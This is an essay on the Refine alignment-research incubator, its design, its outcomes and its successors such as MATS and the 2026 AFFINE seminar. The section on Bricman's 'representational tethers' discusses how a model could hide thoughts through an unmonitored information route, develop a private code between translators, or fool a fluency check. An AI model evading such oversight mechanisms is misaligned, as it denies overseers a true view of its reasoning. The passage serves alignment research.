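A commenter on Conjecture's April post agreed that if alignment goes well, people will probably have found a variety of approaches, but doubted that deliberately increasing variety would help. The commenter argued that variety tends to follow when many people think carefully about a problem, and that pushing for it directly may produce "a lot of wacky approaches" from people who gave up careful thinking too early. The commenter added that much of what looks like garbage at first is garbage, and that although many odd ideas in the history of science solved some problem, alignment researchers need to solve a specific one.

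This seems right, and it identifies the weakest part of the model. People with unusual minds may produce unusual ideas, but Shimi had no evidence of how often such ideas are useful. His safeguards were the two taught weeks and the mentor's feedback, which were also the parts of Refine most likely to make fellows think alike. The commenter still fully supported having places that help people look for new approaches, since working on existing ideas was much easier.

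*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, from April 2023, supports Refine's methods but opposes its purpose. The writer wanted MATS to teach much more philosophy of science, and cited Shimi's account of why alignment is hard as one reason. University students are expected to learn the subject from their supervisors over several years, but a programme lasting a few months has to teach it directly, as Refine had done in August 2022.

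But the writer also complained that much alignment research on LessWrong rested on intuition instead of established scientific theories, which was one reason it didn't accumulate. In the comments, the writer quoted and disagreed with the first line of Shimi's July post, arguing that with limited resources and short timelines, the best number of conceptual approaches was probably five to seven, or even fewer. Three or four sound ones used together might cover nearly all the complexity of human values, so most effort should go into maturing approaches that already had momentum. On this view, newcomers should build on established science and existing approaches before looking for a new one.

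A director of MATS replied that the programme did not endorse "maximizing originality" either. In MATS's view, good original research came from broad knowledge across disciplines, deep technical knowledge and careful thinking about how one knows things. But the director agreed with Shimi more than the letter's writer did, and saw some chance that alignment would need radically new paradigms.

Neither side had much to support its numbers. The writer's estimate assumes that existing approaches would be enough in combination, while Shimi's case assumes they would not. The reply does show that MATS had moved some way towards Refine's methods. In its winter 2022–23 round, MATS ran workshops on research strategy and had staff help participants individually with theirs, and it planned workshops on originality for the following summer.

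## How the first cohort tested the design

During the programme Shimi held three "blog post days", when fellows tried to write and publish something. The first followed a week of readings, discussions and exercises about epistemology, according to his *Refine's First Blog Post Day*. The second, on 19 August 2022, came after their first week of work on their own ideas and produced fewer posts. In *Refine's Second Blog Post Day*, he wrote that even the fellows who published nothing had done interesting research, or found exciting things to read, while trying. For the third, in mid-September, they had most of a week. He wrote in *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* that he was mostly pushing them to generate and revise ideas, and would concentrate in October on making their work legible.

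That order fits a design built on quick cycles of ideas and feedback. It also left the fellows only the last month to turn a rough idea into something a grantmaker or established researcher could judge.

The Alignment Forum lists a wide variety of posts under Refine. Chin asked what would follow from treating AI safety as an ordinary engineering safety problem, gave his thoughts on a course about machine-learning safety, and wrote a newcomer's guide to the field. Gietelink Oldenziel published "All the posts I will never write". Posts like these can be useful, but most of them don't propose a research direction, so counting posts is a poor way to estimate how many new directions Refine produced.

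### One fellow's proposal

Paul Bricman wrote a series of proposals at Refine. His first two were procedures for working out human preferences. Neither required anyone to specify the final goal in advance, but he saw a weakness in both, since everyone had to trust the procedure. He then proposed "representational tethers", which would instead push an AI model to think in concepts that people can understand.

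Suppose that h is the model's internal state at some point in its processing. One translator, T, turns h into a human form, either brain activity or written language, and a second, B, turns the result back. Training would penalise two things:

- the difference between h and B(T(h)), which is large if the translation loses information;
- the difference between T(h) and real human brain activity or text, which is large if the translation looks nothing like what people produce.

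Bricman borrowed the terms "adequacy" and "fluency" from machine translation for these two requirements. Either is easy to meet alone. For example, the translator could encode any thought perfectly by using two brain states as 0 and 1, but the result would look nothing like a person thinking. Meeting both is hard unless the model's concepts are already close to human ones, so training should push the model towards such concepts. Bricman also suggested replacing h with B(T(h)) during processing, so that the model could use only what had survived the translation. He thought the version with written language was by far the most realistic, since people could read the model's intermediate thoughts and perhaps edit them.

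He stated three assumptions: that human thoughts are patterns of brain activity, which someone could reconstruct with enough data; that the model has a narrow layer that all its information must pass through; and that people will probably not manage to define human values exactly before they build transformative AI. The second assumption matters most for safety, because a model with another route for information could keep some of its thoughts out of the translation.

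Bricman acknowledged several limits. The two translators might settle on a private code, for instance by always swapping "red" and "blue". A capable model might learn to fool the measure of fluency. A person might need an hour to read one second of the model's thinking, or might find it as hard to follow as a sixteenth-century scribe would find a modern biochemistry textbook. The proposal also does not specify what goal the model should have, and Bricman offered it only as part of a solution.

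Bricman's proposal is a reasonable example of what Shimi's cycle was for. He moved on from earlier ideas, spelled out the new one's assumptions, listed where it might fail, and thanked Shimi and three other fellows for feedback. But the proposal isn't a radical departure, since it mostly concerns models built with current machine-learning methods, and Bricman acknowledged that it was loosely related to half a dozen others. One version had a "huge overlap" with a recent idea of Eric Drexler's.

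### What the outside evaluators thought

In July, Shimi had announced that Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth would evaluate the fellows' research. Each had committed to look at the work of at least a few fellows and say whether it excited them. Their evaluations were the part of the design best able to correct for Shimi's own view of his programme.

The five evaluators' individual verdicts do not seem to be public. In Conjecture's November retrospective on Refine, Shimi wrote that multiple alignment researchers found the fellows had a deep model of the alignment problem by the end. He didn't name these researchers or say whether they were the five evaluators. The feedback he reported is about how well the fellows understood the problem, but the evaluators had promised to judge the research.

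Shimi added in a footnote that some fellows had already been working in alignment, so not all of their understanding came from Refine. Some of the feedback was negative, but he gave more weight to the positive comments because he thought alignment researchers were negative by default. That may be true of the field, but nobody else can check how he weighed the comments without seeing them.

### Zero out of five

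Shimi described the target as conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas", and scored the cohort 0 out of 5. At the time he wrote:

- two fellows were pursuing their own research bets, which were not radically different from established approaches;
- one was still building a research bet;
- one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building;
- one felt they still needed to improve their skills before working directly on alignment.

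Shimi did not say which fellow was which. He scored the cohort by a stricter standard than his April goal, which was for each fellow to finish with one bet worth funding for another six months. By the April goal, two of the five at least had a bet they were pursuing, and a third might have found one later. The stricter standard wasn't new, since Shimi had wanted unfamiliar ideas from the start. But he never said how different an agenda had to be to count as radically different, and the result depends heavily on that.

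Shimi also listed benefits. The fellows had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which he found exciting. They had become more productive, some at writing and others at revising ideas, and had met many alignment researchers. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. He expected most of them, if not all, to make relevant contributions to the field.

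The evaluation of the first cohort had no comparison group. The survey asked five participants to guess what they would have done without Refine, just after they had spent three months being paid to take part and getting help from the person who ran it. When a commenter on Conjecture's retrospective asked whether there were statistics for MATS or other programmes meant to produce conceptual researchers, Shimi knew of none. So nobody could say whether 0 out of 5 was worse than the result the same people would have had in an apprenticeship.

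Shimi also did the scoring himself. A director usually has reason to make a programme look good, so a score of zero is more believable than a high score would have been. But by then he had decided he would rather work on something else, and a clear failure made it easier to stop.

### Why Shimi thought it had failed

Shimi gave three diagnoses, which he summed up as a lack of optimization. The first was where he had advertised. Recruiting among effective altruists and rationalists had brought him people who were alike in many ways, with no chance that a linguist or a sociologist would apply. He noted that even PIBBSS, which had a more diverse cohort, had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

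His second diagnosis was that he should have selected much harder for people who wanted to start on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, could tolerate the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generate their own ideas, and make mistakes and learn from them. Most of the fellows did well on these traits overall, but each needed to improve on at least one. These traits would help someone survive as an independent researcher, but apart from generating ideas, they have little to do with how unusual the person's research will be.

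The third was that Refine had too little structured teaching. Shimi had mostly discussed unbounded atomic optimization and epistemological vigilance with the fellows and given feedback on their ideas. He now wanted more explicit exercises, an early effort to find as many holes as possible in models of alignment, and a quick overview of the state of the art. He thought that if fellows had understood the problem in detail from the start, they would have brought him ideas that needed less work to connect to alignment, and his mentoring would have been far more effective.

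Shimi's third diagnosis, that the fellows had learned too little, too slowly, is in tension with the original design. In July, he had kept the teaching short and worried that newcomers would absorb other people's assumptions. He might be right both times, since teaching people to attack existing models is different from teaching them to accept one. But the first and third remedies together would make the programme much harder to run. A linguist with no background in alignment would need more teaching than the 2022 fellows did, and would have less of the three months left for research.

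All three are plausible guesses from a single cohort. Shimi published nothing that would let anyone test them, such as a comparison of how the fellows who already knew the field did against the others.

### Doubts about the target

Shimi then questioned whether Refine had pursued the right goal. He had become suspicious of indirect goals such as creating new researchers, because they leave the hardest question, what has to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought this could be the right choice if timelines were long. It might also have been right with short timelines if he had not had a plan of his own.

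In September 2022, while the cohort was still running, *Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, 2022) set out an agenda for Shimi's three-person epistemology team at Conjecture. The team had interviewed alignment researchers, who often said that running experiments, formalising intuitions, unifying separate insights and proving theorems were difficult and took a lot of resources. Shimi pointed out that each of these had sometimes been unnecessary for scientific progress. Einstein, for example, developed relativity without new experiments. Shimi wanted to help researchers notice habits of method that they had stopped questioning, and find alternatives that took fewer resources.

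By September, the team was trying this out on Conjecture's interpretability researchers and the Refine fellows, so the fellows were also a trial group for their mentor's own research. This suggests that his interest was shifting toward that research, though it didn't break his promise that the fellows wouldn't have to work on Conjecture's agendas. By November, he thought he was doing a worse job than most field-builders he knew and neglecting an approach that nobody else was pursuing.

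### What Conjecture did next

Conjecture published its own assessment, *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), the day before Shimi's. The company judged that Refine had worked better as field-building than as research. Most fellows had said its main benefit was being more immersed in the field and understanding the hard parts of alignment better. Conjecture agreed that Refine had fallen short of producing radically different agendas, and ruled out a new cohort for the foreseeable future.

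Refine was typical of Conjecture's work by this standard. Conjecture concluded that most of its work so far, including on interpretability and language models, had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It thought the epistemology team, which Shimi had chosen over Refine, had mostly pointed to the hard problem without making progress on it.

Conjecture had promised in July to scale Refine if it succeeded, so ending the programme was consistent with that promise. It did less to keep its promise to try other ways of creating varied research. Conjecture still believed that a larger portfolio of bets would improve the chances of solving alignment, but it had limited money and decided to concentrate on one agenda that combined interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and research tools.

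Conjecture's remaining field-building supported programmes run by others. Within months of hosting Refine, an alternative to the apprenticeship model, it was providing offices for a London cohort of MATS, the best-known example of that model. It became fiscal sponsor (the organisation that receives and administers the money) for that cohort and for ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which trains people in technical skills. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) records a grant of $457,380 for office space and operations support in October 2022, the last month of Refine. The foundation also recommended $245,000 for Conjecture's work with MATS in 2023 and $223,569 for ARENA. Conjecture called the sponsorship a "bright spot".

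Shimi was happy with this. When a commenter asked whether someone should fill the gap with a second Refine, he answered that he had already given the MATS organisers some of his ideas, including productive mistakes and a basic reading list from the history of science. He also had the impression that MATS was trying to show participants more of the field than their mentor's view. The main thing he did not expect MATS to do was reach people with very different backgrounds. He thought PIBBSS had a fair chance of doing that, though he said Refine hadn't managed it either.

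### How strict should the test be?

*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, which MATS published in May 2024, reported that funders of independent researchers would prefer more proposals within a few existing directions to "a profusion of speculative new agendas". If these funders were representative, a Refine graduate with an unfamiliar idea would have struggled to get funding.

The forum commenter TsviBT objected that the most useful direct help for alignment would come from ideas outside the current paradigms, and that the field's money and attention discouraged newcomers from looking for them. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that his programme wanted to support novel ideas where it could, "but we aren't Refine". Joe Collman answered in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies* that MATS didn't need to become Refine, but that not currently doing something was no argument against doing some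 of it.

Collman also considered Refine more of a success than Shimi did. He thought counting only genuinely new directions was a bit harsh, because very few people will find one even when a programme does everything right. He expected the most common kind of success to be a variation on an existing approach, and two of the fellows had achieved roughly that.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If each fellow had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding a new direction, a cohort of five would produce none 59% of the time. At one in five, which would be extraordinary for this kind of research, it would still produce none about a third of the time. The result is strong evidence only against the hope that most fellows would succeed.

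TsviBT agreed that the standard should be lower, or at least different. He proposed asking established alignment thinkers whether participants seemed well on the way to promising new directions. They would consider whether participants were resourceful, could produce ideas and discard bad ones, and didn't avoid the hard parts of the problem. This is a better test for a short programme, but it depends on the judges. Refine had lined up five suitable ones, so the lack of published verdicts is a greater loss.

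Both also thought three months was too short. TsviBT estimated that getting started on a conceptual direction takes about ten times as long, or two and a half years. Collman warned that a much longer programme would demand more of whoever ran it, because it could easily keep people from doing something better. Kidd suggested paying for more exploratory doctorates, but the other two doubted that many supervisors would allow the necessary freedom. Kidd doubted that giving talented young people stipends for one to three years would work without mentors and useful feedback, which Refine had provided for only three months.

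### A seminar without required output

In 2026 another programme tried to give newcomers room to think about alignment from the beginning. Thirty people took part in AFFINE's seminar at Hostačov, near Prague, which ran from 28 April to 28 May, according to its *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*.

Like Shimi, AFFINE's organisers argued in their retrospective that researchers still couldn't state the core problems of alignment satisfactorily, and that funding and status rewarded work that outsiders could quickly understand. They also argued that most field-building programmes expected results within months, so newcomers accepted an existing framing of the problem too early. The organisers had a rival programme to promote, but their opinion suggests that the gap Shimi saw in 2022 had not obviously closed.

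They also had an argument that was much weaker in 2022. AI systems were becoming very good at research on well-specified questions, such as those in coding and technical mathematics, so the organisers expected that people would be most needed to find the right questions. If so, training another person to extend an existing agenda is worth less than it was when Refine began.

AFFINE relied much less on any single mentor. It listed 19 mentors, including Kosoy, who had agreed to evaluate Refine's output, and Linda Linsefors, one of the five Refine fellows. Participants learned mostly from each other, using an app where they could mark topics they were willing to explain. This addresses Shimi's worry about newcomers absorbing one mentor's assumptions more directly than his own solution of using a generalist mentor. However, a group that teaches itself can also converge on shared assumptions.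 AFFINE's retrospective doesn't mention Refine, and the resemblance may simply come from people noticing the same problem.

AFFINE also asked for no papers or posts. At first, participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them plainly that they were there for ambitious theory and should not expect to make significant headway in a month. At Refine, Shimi had tried to avoid judging fellows while they worked, but he still held blog post days and expected a fundable bet at the end.

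AFFINE is even harder to evaluate than Refine. Its organisers said the best measure would be how freely participants came to think, but admitted they couldn't measure this. On average, participants rated how strongly they would recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6. Like Refine's leaving survey, these ratings show that participants valued the experience, but not whether any of them will produce a new approach.

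For the next seminar, the organisers wanted a curriculum that starts with the hard problems and the flaws in existing models, much as Shimi had wanted after Refine. They also wanted fewer scheduled activities and more time at whiteboards.

The one-month seminar was even shorter than Refine, but the organisers had planned a longer stage from the start. Their Manifund crowdfunding page, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, described an 11-month fellowship after the seminar. By February 2026, a private funder had covered the seminar, but the organisers were still raising money for the fellowship. AFFINE has since scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and is again seeking money for a longer fellowship.
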